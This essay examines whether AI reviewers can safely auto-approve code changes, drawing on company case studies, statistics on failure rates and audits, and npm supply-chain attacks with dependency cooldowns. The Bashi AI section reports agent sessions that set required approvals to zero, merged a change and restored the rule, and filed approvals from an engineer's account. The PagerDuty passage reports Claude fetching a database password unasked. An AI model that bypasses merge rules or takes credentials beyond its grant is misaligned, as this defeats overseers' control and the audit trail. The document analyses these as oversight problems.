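A reviewer who reads a correct change closely may have nothing to add, so an approval without comments is not necessarily careless. The quick approvals are stronger evidence of careless review, although five minutes is plenty for a one-line edit. Almost half of the earlier reviews produced comments. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that linked greater participation in reviews with fewer defects after release.

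*How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%* (Stark, 2026) describes how Ona, which sells software for running coding agents, chose which changes to approve automatically. For two weeks, the company recorded changes to which the human reviewer had added nothing except approval. It then wrote six criteria that describe those changes. For example, a change must be under 1,000 lines and must not touch login code, database migrations or infrastructure. Observing reviews first is sensible, but this method cannot distinguish changes that needed no scrutiny from those that reviewers failed to scrutinize.

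The only rollback in Vercel's trial that involved an incident came from a change to the site's redirects, the rules that send visitors from one address to another. The classifier had correctly labelled the change high risk, but a person then reviewed it, wrongly approved it and merged it. The case shows a limit of the whole arrangement, since sending a change to a person doesn't ensure that they look at it closely.

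Vercel hoped that reviewers with fewer changes to read would read them better. Their workload fell from 13 changes a week to about five, but the share of high-risk changes that got cursory approval fell only from 12.4% to 11.9%. The share of reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. Reviewers may have used the extra time well, or they may have learned what to look for from the classifier's warning.

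### A change unlike the others

Suppose an engineer changes how long browsers may keep a stored copy of the sign-up page, from one minute to one year. The edit changes a single number and contains no reference to passwords, payments or databases. The classifier may find nothing to quote as evidence of risk, in which case it labels the change low risk. If the page turns out to have a fault, some visitors could keep seeing the faulty copy long after Vercel has fixed the original.

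Phamous and colleagues tuned the classifier to err towards false alarms rather than missed dangers. This helps with dangers covered by its instructions, but a change with a danger nobody has thought of merges by default. RADAR instead requires a positive sign that a change is safe. Vercel could get a similar effect by adding a third label, "unfamiliar", for changes that resemble nothing in the record, and sending those changes to a person.

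The trial's clean record is weak evidence that unfamiliar kinds of changes are safe. If 20 of the 671 changes were of an unfamiliar kind, the absence of failures among them would support an upper limit no lower than 14% on their failure rate.

Each of Vercel's risk assessments includes a link marked "Incorrect?" that engineers can click to report a mistake. The system logs the report and notifies the team, which examines the change. If the classifier was wrong, the team adds the change to the examples it uses to test the classifier, so a later version that makes the same mistake will fail a test.

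This process depends on somebody noticing the error, and authors are much more likely to notice when a harmless change is labeled high-risk, because they have to wait for a review. When a dangerous change is labeled low-risk, its author can merge it at once, and often nobody else will look at it. The examples may therefore come to consist mostly of false alarms, and a team that keeps correcting those could gradually make the classifier too lenient. Regular checks on a random sample of changes labeled low-risk would balance the examples by finding dangerous changes that were mislabeled.

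### Customer.io, Intercom and Rewind

Customer.io, which makes software for messaging customers, reports a similar record. Bates writes in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* that the company's AI reviewer approved more than 500 changes over three months without a production incident, and that it approves over 60% of all changes.

The reviewer first measures a change's complexity by the lines, files and components involved. It then raises the rating if the change touches a risky area such as permissions. Finally, it considers tests, feature flags and rollback plans, which make a change more trustworthy but no simpler. More complex changes need more of this evidence. People always review changes to the architecture or infrastructure and changes that break existing behaviour. This approach handles unfamiliar changes better than Vercel's default, because a lack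 of evidence counts against approval.

Zero incidents in 500 changes supports an upper limit of 0.6% on the incident rate. The result is not surprising, because at Meta's average of about two incidents per thousand changes, 500 changes would have a 37% chance of causing none, even without selecting the safe ones. Bates gives no revert count or comparison group.

Intercom, which makes customer-service software, reported in *AI is approving our pull requests* (April 2026) that AI approves more than 19% of its changes with no human reviewer. A pilot of just over 100 changes had no reverts, which supports an upper limit of about 3% on the revert rate. In the first four weeks of the wider release, another 497 changes reached production without a person's approval, but Intercom gives no separate revert count for them.

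Intercom's backend code, the part that runs on its servers, had a revert rate of 0.53% when AI wrote it and 5.39% when people wrote it. This tenfold difference is very weak evidence about whether AI approval is safe, because the rates are grouped by who wrote the code, not by who approved it. Agents drive over 93% of Intercom's changes, so people must have approved about four-fifths of the agents' work. The few changes that engineers still write themselves may also be the hardest ones.

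The AI reviewer also does not approve changes that are too large, complex or broad, so the ones it approves are easier than average. Intercom adds that people had approved every product change that caused a past outage. That has to be true when people approve every change, however good their reviews are.

*Review is the bottleneck now* (North, 2026) describes a different test at Rewind, which backs up companies' data. For a week, Rewind's AI reviewer gave verdicts on changes without affecting them. Rewind would let it approve changes only if people agreed with at least 90% of its approvals, and they agreed with about 99%. People rarely refuse easy changes, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. If reviewers object to 0.9% of low-risk changes, as at Vercel, a program that approved every one without reading it would also reach about 99% agreement. North acknowledges that the sample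 was small and that many of the approved changes were routine version updates.

### GitHub offers approval to everyone

These companies built their own systems, but in September GitHub introduced a similar approval option for customers on its paid Copilot plans. Each review by Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, now includes an opinion on whether the change is ready to approve. If administrators turn the option on, Copilot's approval counts towards the repository's required number of approvals. Administrators can limit this to certain file paths, and a new edit cancels an earlier approval.

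Smith (2026) suggests in *GitHub Puts Copilot in the Approval Seat for Pull Requests* that a team could let Copilot approve documentation changes while people keep control of login and payment code. Dividing changes by file path is a reasonable start, although a path shows where a change is but not what it does.

According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot reads a repository's review instructions from the branch that contains the proposed change. This lets a team test new instructions, but a change could also alter the instructions used to review it. Leaving the instruction files out of the paths that Copilot may approve should reduce this risk. In August, GitHub (2026) extended Copilot's reviews to changes written by bots, including its own coding agent. The approval settings it announced in September limit approvals by path but not by author. At Rewind, by contrast, a person must merge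 every change that a bot wrote.

GitHub has published no figure for how often Copilot's approvals are right. According to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, the company judges the reviewer in everyday use by counting developers' reactions to its comments and checking whether they resolve the problems before merging. Both measures cover only the 71% of reviews in which Copilot commented. The safety of its approvals depends on how often it makes no comment on a faulty change, and neither measure can show that for the other 29%. Ona made the same leap when it treated an 88% acceptance rate for its agent's comments as a reason to let the agent approve changes.

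GitHub's *Application card*, which predates the approval feature, warns that Copilot may miss problems, especially in large or complex changes, and advises customers to use it to supplement human review, not replace it. GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) says that since 6 November users have been able to report an approval opinion they disagree with. Those reports could eventually provide some evidence, though only about errors that people notice.

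The same update allows Copilot to switch to another model when its preferred one is unavailable. A customer's record of good approvals may therefore include approvals by several models. Ona treats a new model as a material change to its approval policy, and a senior manager must consent to any such change.

Independent tests give only a rough idea of Copilot's accuracy. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) tested whether Copilot's reviews helped two Claude models repair changes that broke a project's rules. The reviews did not significantly raise the repair rate on 24 defective changes. On five clean changes, each model made needless edits in 12 of 15 runs after reading Copilot's comments. Copilot had its default settings and no instructions about the projects' rules, so a team that supplies such instructions might get better results.

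Yang and colleagues tested how well review agents find bugs that people had confirmed. They used Copilot's command-line tool, which is separate from the Copilot reviewer that can approve changes. With the best model, Claude Opus 5, the tool found 71.9% of the bugs in 1,000 open-source changes within its first five comments. It found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the merge and 64.2% of those discovered afterwards. Results were up to 25.5% worse on a large company's private code, where more of the bugs required knowledge of the project. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested other agents on other bugs in *CR-Bench-v2*, and the strongest agent found about a third.

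The difference between these two results is large enough to change whether a team should skip human review. Suppose 2% of the team's changes contain a bug, and the AI reviewer approves every change in which it finds none. If it finds 72% of the bugs, about 0.6% of the approved changes will contain one. If it finds a third, about 1.3% will. The earlier break-even rate was 1%, based on a $50 review and a $5,000 failure. So if a human review would catch the remaining bugs, the team should rely on the AI reviewer's approvals if it finds 72% of bugs, but keep human review if it finds only a third.

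## PagerDuty's plan for fifty groups of changes

PagerDuty, which sells software for handling outages, published its rules for automatic merging before it had merged anything under them. *Before AI Ships Code, Show Me the Receipts* (July 2026) describes how an AI agent could earn permission to merge one kind of change at a time. When it was published, the system only labelled real changes and collected evidence, while people continued to approve the changes. PagerDuty does not appear to have announced since then that automatic merging has begun, so there are no results to judge the plan by.

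### Ten categories and five tiers

PagerDuty analysed a few thousand changes from the previous six months and derived ten categories of work, ordered by usual risk. They range from documentation, configuration changes and dependency updates near the low end to new features and schema migrations, which alter the structure of a database, near the high end. Each change also gets an impact tier from one to five, based on how far it reaches and how easily the team could undo it. A tier-five change might be a mechanical edit to one file, while a tier-one change might affect several services. Ten categories and five tiers make fifty groups, each with its own record.

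A language model assigns the labels twice. It first reads the task description and the agent's plan, so that risky work can get extra oversight before the agent writes any code. A second classifier then reads the finished edit and confirms or corrects the label. Suppose the task is to correct an example in the documentation, but the agent decides that the example is right and edits the default setting instead. The planned documentation change has become a configuration change, which has a different record. A team could reasonably send any such mismatch to a person, because the agent has done something other than what it proposed.

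A group becomes eligible for automatic approval when PagerDuty has seen enough examples and the group's *changeless approval rate* is above a set threshold. This rate is the share of the agent's changes that a person approved without asking for revisions. PagerDuty has not published the thresholds or the number of examples it requires.

Any change that no policy covers stays with a person. This default is safer than Vercel's, but it only guards against automating changes in groups with little record. It can miss an unfamiliar change in a group with a long record, because the classifier has to assign every change to a group. For example, an edit that makes browsers cache a page for a year would probably be classed as configuration, and might be merged automatically on the record of much more ordinary settings changes.

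The repository also has to meet PagerDuty's conditions, which Reddy (2026) lists in *98.7% adoption was the easy part*. They include gradual releases, meaningful test coverage and mutation testing, in which a tool plants small faults in the code to check whether the tests detect them.

### What fifty separate records would cost

Small groups make comparisons fairer, but each needs its own 299 clean changes to support a 1% ceiling. Fifty groups need

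50 × 299 = 14,950

clean changes, and more if any of them fail. Even then, a few groups could pass by luck. Keeping the chance of even one such mistake to 5% would take 688 clean changes per group, or 34,400 in total.

Changes also aren't spread evenly across groups. If an agent makes 500 changes a month, a group that receives 1% of them gets five a month and would need five years to reach 299. By then, the company would have replaced the agent's model several times.

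Groups with few changes therefore have to stay manual or pool their changes with other groups. PagerDuty plans to apply one rule to several groups where that makes sense, but has not explained whether those groups would also pool their changes. Pooling is risky when one group is much smaller than the others. If a group supplies 2% of a pool, only about six of the 299 clean changes come from it, and six clean changes alone support a ceiling of 39% on its failure rate. Pooling is easier to defend for groups that would fail in similar ways, such as two tiers of documentation.

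The total is less daunting in practice because nobody has to automate all fifty groups. PagerDuty would start where small tasks are frequent. It estimated from the timing of engineers' commits that more than half of its changes took less than an hour of active work. But that estimate covers only the time spent writing a change, which an agent saves even if a person still reviews the result. Automatic merging would also save the reviewer's time, which the estimate leaves out.

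### What an approval rate measures

The changeless approval rate depends on the reviewers as well as the changes. If a share q of the changes is bad, reviewers send back a share s of the bad ones, and they also send back a share f of the good ones, then

changeless approval rate = (1 − q)(1 − f) + q(1 − s)

The table applies this to two invented groups.

| | Careful reviewers | Hurried reviewers |
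|---|---|---|
| Changes that are bad | 2% | 10% |
| Bad changes sent back | 80% | 10% |
| Good changes sent back | 20% | 2% |
| Changeless approval rate | 78.8% | 97.2% |
| Approved changes that are bad | 0.5% | 9.3% |

A 95% threshold would automate the group with five times as many bad changes and leave the better group to people. PagerDuty acknowledges that an approval looks the same whether the change was excellent or nobody examined it closely. Changing the threshold doesn't help, because the groups are ranked in the wrong order.

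Hurried review, like the five-minute approvals at Vercel, is common enough to matter. Intercom warns that people under time pressure start approving AI-written code after a glance. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that most AI-generated changes in a large set of GitHub projects received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews that did take place.

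Reviewers may also approve changes out of habit. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied agents' attempts to make open-source programs faster. A project's earlier merge rate and the agent's track record explained merge decisions better than anything in the changes did. Most of the merged tests also passed on the original code, so they could not have shown that the program had become faster. The study is observational, and some projects may attract better changes. But if reviewers approve an agent's changes partly because they approved earlier ones, its approval record will make the evidence for its quality look stronger than it is.

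PagerDuty also worries that the early record comes from engineers who volunteer to use a new agent, who are more likely to believe in it and forgive its mistakes. The rate may therefore fall when everyone else starts using it.

### Approvals that an agent filed

Approval records can mislead even about who approved a change. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) examined 786 changes that Bashi AI merged between July and October. The start-up has three engineers, including Manji, and was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, an outside examination of how a company protects its customers' data. It had chosen to use a second person's approval as evidence that it controlled software changes.

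From 3 October, all 263 changes that people or their agents merged into the main branch had a valid approval and a passing test run. For 192 of them, the approval came from one of the other two engineers' accounts. The other 71 had only approvals that a Claude Code session had filed from Manji's account. Of those 71, 57 also carried markers of an agent's work, so agents were involved in both the change and its approval, while GitHub's record showed two people.

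No agent had broken a rule. Manji had set up a session to check colleagues' changes and file approvals. Manji made some of the decisions and left others to the session, but nobody recorded which, so nobody can now establish who decided each one. As Manji points out, the 71 approvals do not prove that 71 human decisions were missing. But all 71 would count as a person's judgement in an approval rate.

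Genuine human approvals also caused problems. One engineer approved two changes on the condition that someone fix a misleading figure first. GitHub recorded these as ordinary approvals, and both changes merged without the fix. PagerDuty's measure might well count them as approved without revisions. The same engineer usually read much of each agent-built change but not every line, and relied on review agents to read the code, run the tests and draft the review.

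The data cover one small team, and Manji directed the agents, manages the engineers and used Claude to help with the analysis. The counts are still hard to dismiss, because they come from GitHub's records and saved session logs. Manji proposes giving agents their own accounts and counting only approvals from named people. Intercom already labels every change that its AI approves, and it consulted its auditors before expanding the system. Such labels at least let a team exclude the agent's approvals from the rate.

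### The outcomes nobody sees

PagerDuty recognises that once a group of changes is automated, people stop giving new approvals for it, however careful and genuine the earlier ones were. The group's approval rate can then look excellent for years because it includes no new decisions.

Statisticians call a closely related difficulty the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) illustrates it with bail. A court learns whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge releases them, and judges do not release people at random. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same difficulty at a company that made small loans. When an AI system would have decided differently from a loan officer, the company could see whether the borrower repaid only if the officer had approved the loan.

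For code, the gap also exists before automation. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 changes. Reviewers approve 950 unchanged and send back 50 for revision. Five of the approved changes later fail. If the team had merged all 1,000 unrevised, the failure rate would have been 0.5% if none of the 50 was harmful and 5.5% if all of them were. The break-even rate of 1% lies between these, so the team can't decide whether to automate from the record alone. It could narrow the range by running the original versions of those 50 changes in an isolated copy of the software.

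After a group is automated, the team can see whether a merged change causes an incident, but no longer whether a reviewer would have objected to it. New review decisions come only from groups that are still manual. Those groups are probably riskier or rarer, so their reviews are weak evidence about the automated ones.

Research on selective labels offers a fairly clear remedy in leaving some decisions to chance. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2019) shows that learning from data collected under a fixed cutoff can lead to another poor cutoff, because the first one determines which outcomes anyone sees. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two conditions for an exact estimate: every kind of case must have some chance of being observed, and that chance must not depend on anything relevant that is missing from the record.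 A random audit meets both conditions by design, unlike an audit of changes that somebody found suspicious.

The main reason to keep a small random audit running permanently is that an agent's failure rate can change with every new model. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) provides a weaker reason. Wei analysed a decision-maker who learns an outcome only by accepting a case. If the aim is the best average result over an unlimited future, the best policy always accepts some cases, whatever the evidence so far. If later rewards count for less than immediate ones, the best policy can be to stop accepting cases, and therefore stop learning, for good. The parallel with audits is loose, because a software team learns by inspecting changes rather than by accepting them, and Wei assumed a success rate that never changes.

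### How much an audit can find

PagerDuty plans to have people review a sample of automatically merged changes. The sample has to be larger than intuition suggests. If 1% of changes are bad and an auditor inspects 50, the probability of finding none is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

or about 60%. That assumes the auditor spots every fault. An auditor who spots 70% of them would find nothing about 70% of the time. Fifty clean audits support a ceiling of only 5.8%, even with a perfect auditor.

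Auditing 50 changes a month would give a 95% chance of finding at least one fault within six months. If the group merges 500 changes a month, about 30 bad changes would have merged by then, and the audits would have found about three. Audits are much better at detecting a serious decline. If the failure rate rose to 10%, a single monthly audit would miss it about once in 200 times.

A team can get more from the same auditing effort by sampling risky changes more heavily. It might audit 20% of configuration changes and 2% of documentation changes. To estimate the total number of faults, it would then count each fault found in a configuration change as five and each fault found in a documentation change as 50. This estimate is unbiased as long as the team chooses changes at random within each group.

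The auditor's method matters as much as the number of audits. Both engineers in Manji's study said review was most useful when they tested a change against something outside the edit, such as real data or boundary values. One ran a new test five times, and it failed three times, although the automatic checks had passed. An auditor who only rereads the edit may miss whatever an AI reviewer missed. Planting a few known faults among the audited changes would show how many of them the auditor catches.

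PagerDuty also suggests returning a whole group to full review from time to time, to check the record for bias from early adopters. In a group with 100 changes a month, one month of full review takes about as much work as auditing a random twelfth of the changes all year. The month of full review gives a quicker answer and can stop bad changes before they merge. The year-long audit can detect a decline that starts in any month, and reviewers are less likely to be unusually careful for the whole period. A return to full review probably makes most sense after a known change, such as a change to the agent's model.

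### Reverts and later fixes

PagerDuty would also watch reverts, failed releases, incidents and later fixes. Tracking later fixes catches faults that engineers repair without reverting the original change. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) found that 4.5% of merged agent changes received a verified fix within 30 days, 1.62 times the rate for people's changes. Apart from the code itself, the information available at merge did little to predict which changes would need a fix, which supports PagerDuty's plan to keep watching after the merge.

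However, the measured rate of fixes depends heavily on what counts as a fix. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of one company, counted any bug fix that the same author proposed in the same repository within seven days of a change. By that measure, fixes followed about 45% of changes. They followed AI-written changes 5.3 percentage points more often than others, apparently because the people making those changes were busier, not because the code was worse. New features also followed AI-written changes 4.8 points more often, and a bug in the earlier change should not cause its author to build more features.

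A count of later fixes therefore needs a link between each fix and the change that caused the fault. A shared repository is too weak a link, and a shared file is better but still imperfect. Someone could check a sample by hand, as Amazon's experts did for incidents. Even a reliable count would come weeks late and miss faults nobody had noticed, so it can supplement random audits but not replace them.

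### Who withdraws the permission

PagerDuty's engineering leaders decide when to withdraw permission to automate a group of changes. Poor outcomes would inform their decision but not trigger it automatically. Leaders can find out whether three failures had one cause, and they can withdraw permission for reasons a failure count wouldn't show, such as a major launch next week. They can also be slow to act, or reluctant to give up the time that automation saves. Vercel's limits, set before its trial, and the 60-day record that Meta requires of a runbook leave less room for such delay or reluctance.

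An automatic rule acts sooner but sometimes reacts to noise, and this happens more often with fifty groups. Suppose each group merges 100 changes a month, the acceptable failure rate is 0.5%, and the rule withdraws permission after a set number of failures in a month.

| Failures that trigger withdrawal | False withdrawals a month across 50 sound groups | Chance of catching a group whose rate has risen to 5% within a month |
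|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 | 96% |
| 3 | 0.7 | 88% |

Requiring three failures prevents most false withdrawals and still catches most groups that have become much worse. A single failure that costs millions should be enough for withdrawal.

The costs favour acting early. A group with 100 changes a month merges about 25 a week. At a failure rate of 5% and $5,000 per failure, a week's delay in pausing it costs about $6,250. Pausing a sound group for a week costs about $1,250 in reviews, at $50 each. As a sensible compromise, software could return the group to human review as soon as it reaches the limit, and leaders could decide whether to restore its permission. PagerDuty's design could allow this, because the permission is part of a policy that people can edit without changing the agent.

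The agent must not be able to alter that policy itself. At Bashi AI, Manji found that agent sessions had issued every merge-rule change recorded in the session logs. On 29 September, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one change and restored the rule ten seconds later. Reddy describes a milder case at PagerDuty, where an engineer watched Claude fetch a database password, without being asked, because its first credentials lacked the necessary rights. Nothing bad happened, but an agent that can obtain an administrator's credentials may also be able to restore a permission that the leaders have withdrawn.

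## Automatic dependency updates: a routine class that attackers changed

PagerDuty ranks dependency updates near the low end of its risk scale, and many of the changes that Rewind's AI reviewer approved were routine version updates. Teams let software merge such updates years before AI reviewers existed. They had fairly good reasons until attackers began using the updates to deliver harmful code.

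A *dependency* is code that a program uses but somebody else maintains. An online shop might use one library to read dates and another to draw charts. Its developers list these *direct* dependencies in a file, and a program called a package manager downloads them from a public registry. For JavaScript, npm is both a registry and a package manager. Most libraries have dependencies of their own, so the shop also runs *indirect* dependencies that its developers never chose.

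GitHub's Dependabot and Mend's Renovate look for new versions of a project's dependencies and propose each one as a change. Often the change edits only a version number and the *lock file*, which records the exact versions in use. The repository's tests run with the new version, and then a person or a rule merges the change. A one-line edit can bring in thousands of lines of new code that a reviewer doesn't see.

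### Merging by version number

Many libraries number their versions in three parts, such as 2.4.1. By convention, a *patch* raises the last number and only fixes faults. A *minor* version raises the middle number and adds features without breaking existing ones, while a *major* version raises the first number and may break programs that use the library. Teams use these three version types as ready-made change classes.

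The University of Cambridge's *How to enable automerge with renovatebot*, a guide for the university's software teams, describes several levels of automatic merging. The gentle level is for teams with little confidence in their automatic checks, and merges patches and lock-file refreshes. The moderate level also merges minor versions, and has been the default since 10 August 2026. Cambridge requires someone other than the author to approve every change, but it has software approve these updates.

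Renovate's maintainers suggest dividing updates by what the library is for. They find that automatic merging often works well for development tools, such as programs that run tests or check style. Libraries that go into the finished product need good test coverage first.

Both divisions are about the chance that an update breaks something by accident. The version number gives only the maintainer's opinion of that chance. Most package managers don't check whether a release keeps the previous version's behaviour, so maintainers apply the versioning convention as they understand it (Hejderup and Gousios, 2021, *Can We Trust Tests To Automate Dependency Updates?*).

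### Evidence from strangers' projects

Thousands of other projects may install the same new version, and their experience is evidence too. Renovate's *Merge Confidence* describes a service that collects it from users of Mend's Renovate app and adds four badges to each proposed update:

- *age*, the time since the release,
- *adoption*, the share of the package's Renovate users who already have this version,
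- *passing*, the share of updates to it that passed the tests in other projects, and
- *confidence*, a level that combines the other three.

Mend rates its confidence in an update as low if it judges that the update contains breaking changes, and neutral if it has too little data or can't decide. A high rating means the three signals together suggest a very low chance of breakage. For a very high rating, an update must be months old and have either high adoption or very high test results. An npm package can't be rated high in its first three days, because its maintainer can still withdraw it then and leave its users without it.

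A team sets a rule by listing one or more confidence levels in Renovate's configuration file, under the matchConfidence setting described in Mend's *Configure your repository scan to use Smart Merge Control*. The team can then turn on automatic merging for updates at those levels. Only Mend's paying customers and open-source projects with access to its community service can set these rules.

Mend keeps the formula private. It also weights the percentages towards organisations, private repositories and projects with reliable tests, which is sensible but means that "98% passing" may not mean exactly 98% of updates passed. Renovate gives no failure rate for any level, so a team can compare a level with its break-even rate only if it counts its own failures.

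A high passing score can also hide a fault that matters to a particular team. Suppose a new version breaks a function that one project in 20 uses, and tests detect the fault in half of those projects. The update passes in 97.5% of projects and fails in 2.5%, and flaky tests alone could produce a similar failure rate. Most of the passing results are irrelevant to a team that depends on the function, because they come from projects that never call it.

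### What a project's own tests catch

Hejderup and Gousios measured how well a project's own tests detect faults in its dependencies. They collected 521 Java projects with signs of good testing. For each one, they listed the calls its code could make to functions in its dependencies and recorded which of those functions the tests reached. In the median project, the tests reached 58% of direct calls and about 20% of calls to indirect dependencies. The true shares may be somewhat higher, because the list probably included some calls that never happen.

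They then planted simple faults in the dependencies of 262 of these projects, for example by replacing a plus sign with another operator. This produced 1,122,420 artificial updates, each of which should have failed. On average, the tests detected 47% of the faults in direct dependencies and 35% of those in indirect ones.

Those detection rates overstate how many faults tests would catch overall, because Hejderup and Gousios planted faults only in functions that the tests already reached. Tests would miss any fault elsewhere. Multiplying average coverage by the average detection rate suggests that tests would catch about a quarter of all faults in direct dependencies (0.55 × 0.47) and about a tenth in indirect ones (0.26 × 0.35). This estimate is rough because the two averages come from different sets of projects. Projects also varied widely, and a quarter of them detected at least 80% of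 the planted faults in direct dependencies. An organisation therefore has good reason to decide repository by repository.

Hejderup and Gousios also examined 22 real updates that Dependabot proposed in April 2020. They read the code to judge whether each could change the project's behaviour in unexpected ways. Here are their results, sorted by version number.

| Type of update | Updates | Judged unsafe | Unsafe but passed the tests |
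|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Minor | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Major | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The tests missed three of the four unsafe updates. A rule that merged every patch and minor version with passing tests would have merged 17 updates, two of them unsafe. A patches-only rule would have merged nine, all of them safe or unused by the project. This fits the usual ranking of patches as safer than minor versions, but nine updates are too few to rule out an unsafe rate as high as 28%. The projects' maintainers also confirmed only one of the four unsafe verdicts.

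Hejderup and Gousios also built a tool that compares the old and new versions of a library and checks whether the project's code can reach anything that changed. It flagged all four unsafe updates, but also seven of the 15 safe ones, so it is better to have a person review flagged updates than to block them.

### When an update breaks the build

*BUMP*, a collection from the Swedish university KTH, contains 571 dependency updates that broke Java projects, in a form that researchers can reproduce. KTH reports that 43% failed because the project no longer compiled, 33% because it failed its tests, and 21% because it broke a rule about which dependencies it may use. The collection includes only updates that broke the build, so it can't be used to measure how many bad updates tests miss.

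An AI agent can try to repair these failures, using the visible error as a guide. Semgrep's *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages?* (2026) describes a related use, in which the security tools company had Claude change the dependency settings in many repositories. The agent checked each result with the package manager and had up to five attempts to fix any problem before it proposed the change.

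An earlier job shows the weakness of this approach. Claude moved one of Semgrep's services to a different package manager, and the tests passed. But the service now tried to reinstall its dependencies every time it started. It couldn't do this in the read-only environment where it ran, so it crashed for a few minutes. The engineer in charge had also missed the mistake, and afterwards added a test for it.

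A repair can also move an update out of the routine class, for example if the agent rewrites part of the payment code to work with the new version of a library.

### How the updates came to carry malware

In late August 2025, attackers published harmful versions of Nx, a set of JavaScript development tools. According to *Dependency cooldowns*, these versions stole passwords and access keys from thousands of developers before npm removed them after four to five hours. In September, an attacker tricked an npm maintainer into giving up login details and published harmful versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other packages. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* puts the packages' combined downloads at more than 2 billion a week. The added code redirected cryptocurrency payments and was available for about two hours.

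On 31 March 2026, someone took over the account of a maintainer of axios, another widely used npm package. The attacker published two versions that added a new indirect dependency, which gave the attacker remote control of any computer that installed it (Tafani-Dereeper, 2026). npm removed both versions after about three hours.

Update bots were much faster than that. GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning* found that Dependabot made the first change to a public repository within five minutes. At least 895 public repositories moved to a harmful version. In the 527 that GitGuardian could still examine, bots had opened 154 pull requests. Of these, 95 were merged, 50 of them by a bot account. The code generator JHipster received its update 40 minutes after the release and merged it 16 minutes later. Its rule for automatic merging excluded only major versions.

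The two axios releases were numbered 1.14.1 and 0.30.4, so they looked like patches. An attacker who controls a release also chooses its version number, and will choose one that teams merge without reviewing it. Patches could be ranked as the safest class only while the people publishing them were honest.

Tests offer little protection either, because they can't detect malware that leaves a library working normally. With axios, even running the tests was dangerous, because the harmful code ran on installation and a server has to install a package before it can test a program that uses it. If an update failed a later gate, the team would record a caught failure, even though the attacker might already have the server's passwords. This also undermines the advice to start with development tools, because they run on the machines where developers and build systems keep their access keys.

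Human approval would not have solved the problem. People presumably merged the 45 updates that bot accounts did not, and they would normally have seen only a new version number. Δp is therefore close to zero for this kind of failure, and a $50 review has almost no benefit. The cost of an escape is also much higher than for an ordinary broken update, because restoring the old version fixes a broken update but does not recover a stolen key.

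Malicious packages were not new, but Semgrep estimates that newsworthy cases have risen from one or two a year to one or two a month. Thousands of clean updates from quieter years would have given a team little warning of this increase, because they reflect a failure rate that no longer applies.

### Waiting periods

Toolmakers responded mainly by delaying updates. Harmful releases of popular packages rarely stay up for long, so a bot that ignores anything published in the past few days will avoid most of them. Nesbitt (2026) tracks these settings across programming languages in *package managers need to cool down*. In JavaScript, pnpm and Yarn are alternatives to npm's own package manager. The main defaults are now as follows:

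| Tool | Default wait | Default since |
|---|---|---|
| Renovate | 3 days for npm packages, under its "best practices" settings | November 2025 |
| Yarn | 1 day, for new projects | 19 May 2026 |
| Dependabot | 3 days, for all languages | 14 July 2026 |
| pnpm | 1 day | Version 11 |
| npm | None, though users have been able to set one since February 2026 | |

GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) made the wait standard in Dependabot, which had offered it as an option for a year. Other tools use very different waits. Snyk, a security company, has a fixed 21-day wait for its automatic upgrades, while Microsoft's VS Code editor delays automatic extension updates by two hours.

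In August, the University of Cambridge began merging minor versions automatically by default. On 13 October, according to its guide to Renovate, it added a three-day wait after each release, but it did not return these updates to human approval. Because Renovate runs there only on weekdays, a new release can take about six days to appear.

Delaying only the merge of an update would still let malware run on the test server, because the tests install the update first. Renovate's *Minimum Release Age* explains that, by default, the bot doesn't create a branch until a release is old enough, so the tests don't install it before then.

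The wait also has gaps. Renovate doesn't manage indirect dependencies, so it recommends setting a wait in the package manager as well. A wait there would also help with AI agents, which may install packages without using an update bot. GitGuardian describes an agent that installed a compromised version of LiteLLM, a Python library, when it updated the lock file of an experimental project. But the package manager pnpm doesn't strictly enforce its wait by default. If it selects a version that is too new, it adds that version to a list of exceptions and installs it anyway, according to the release notes for *npm pnpm 11.1.3*.

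Dependabot can overestimate a release's age because, for some components that come directly from GitHub, it uses the date of the underlying edit instead of the release date. Nesbitt gives the example of a version prepared 100 days ago and released yesterday, which would pass a seven-day wait. Since version 42, Renovate has treated a release with no date as too new, which is safer.

### How long is long enough?

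The evidence for any particular waiting period is thin. William Woodruff, whose posts in late 2025 did much to popularise waiting, looked at ten prominent attacks and found that eight had lasted less than a week. *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports his estimate that waiting a week or two would reduce exposure by 80–90%. But eight out of ten is consistent with a true share of attacks lasting less than a week anywhere between about 44% and 97%. The ten cases also include only attacks that somebody discovered, so they leave out harmful code that has stayed hidden for a year.

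A one-day wait would have blocked the Nx, chalk and axios releases as well as a three-day wait. GitHub cites a review of 21 incidents in which several harmful versions disappeared within hours, and presents three days as a compromise between safety and staying up to date. GitHub acknowledges that waiting does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by a maintainer, or a compromised build system. ReversingLabs quotes a warning that patient attackers will delay their code until the wait is over.

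### Does waiting depend on other people's misfortune?

Paterson (2026), in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, objects that waiting works only because other people update first. Those people become unpaid testers, and those who wait are safe once some of the testers have been attacked. Paterson argues that if everybody waited three days, attacks would just be discovered three days later.

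Woodruff replied that security companies detect the malware, and that they have a financial reason to do so quickly. Scanners can examine a package as soon as it appears, whether or not anybody has installed it. He also thought it unrealistic to expect everyone to wait.

Both could be partly right, depending on how each attack is discovered. If a scanner would find the malware within a day, a three-day wait protects everyone, even if everyone adopts it, but if only a victim would notice, universal waiting gains nothing. Victims do sometimes notice first. In GitGuardian's LiteLLM case, an unusual load on the system revealed the infection, which existing monitoring had missed. Counting how many recent attacks scanners found before any victim did would do much to settle the dispute.

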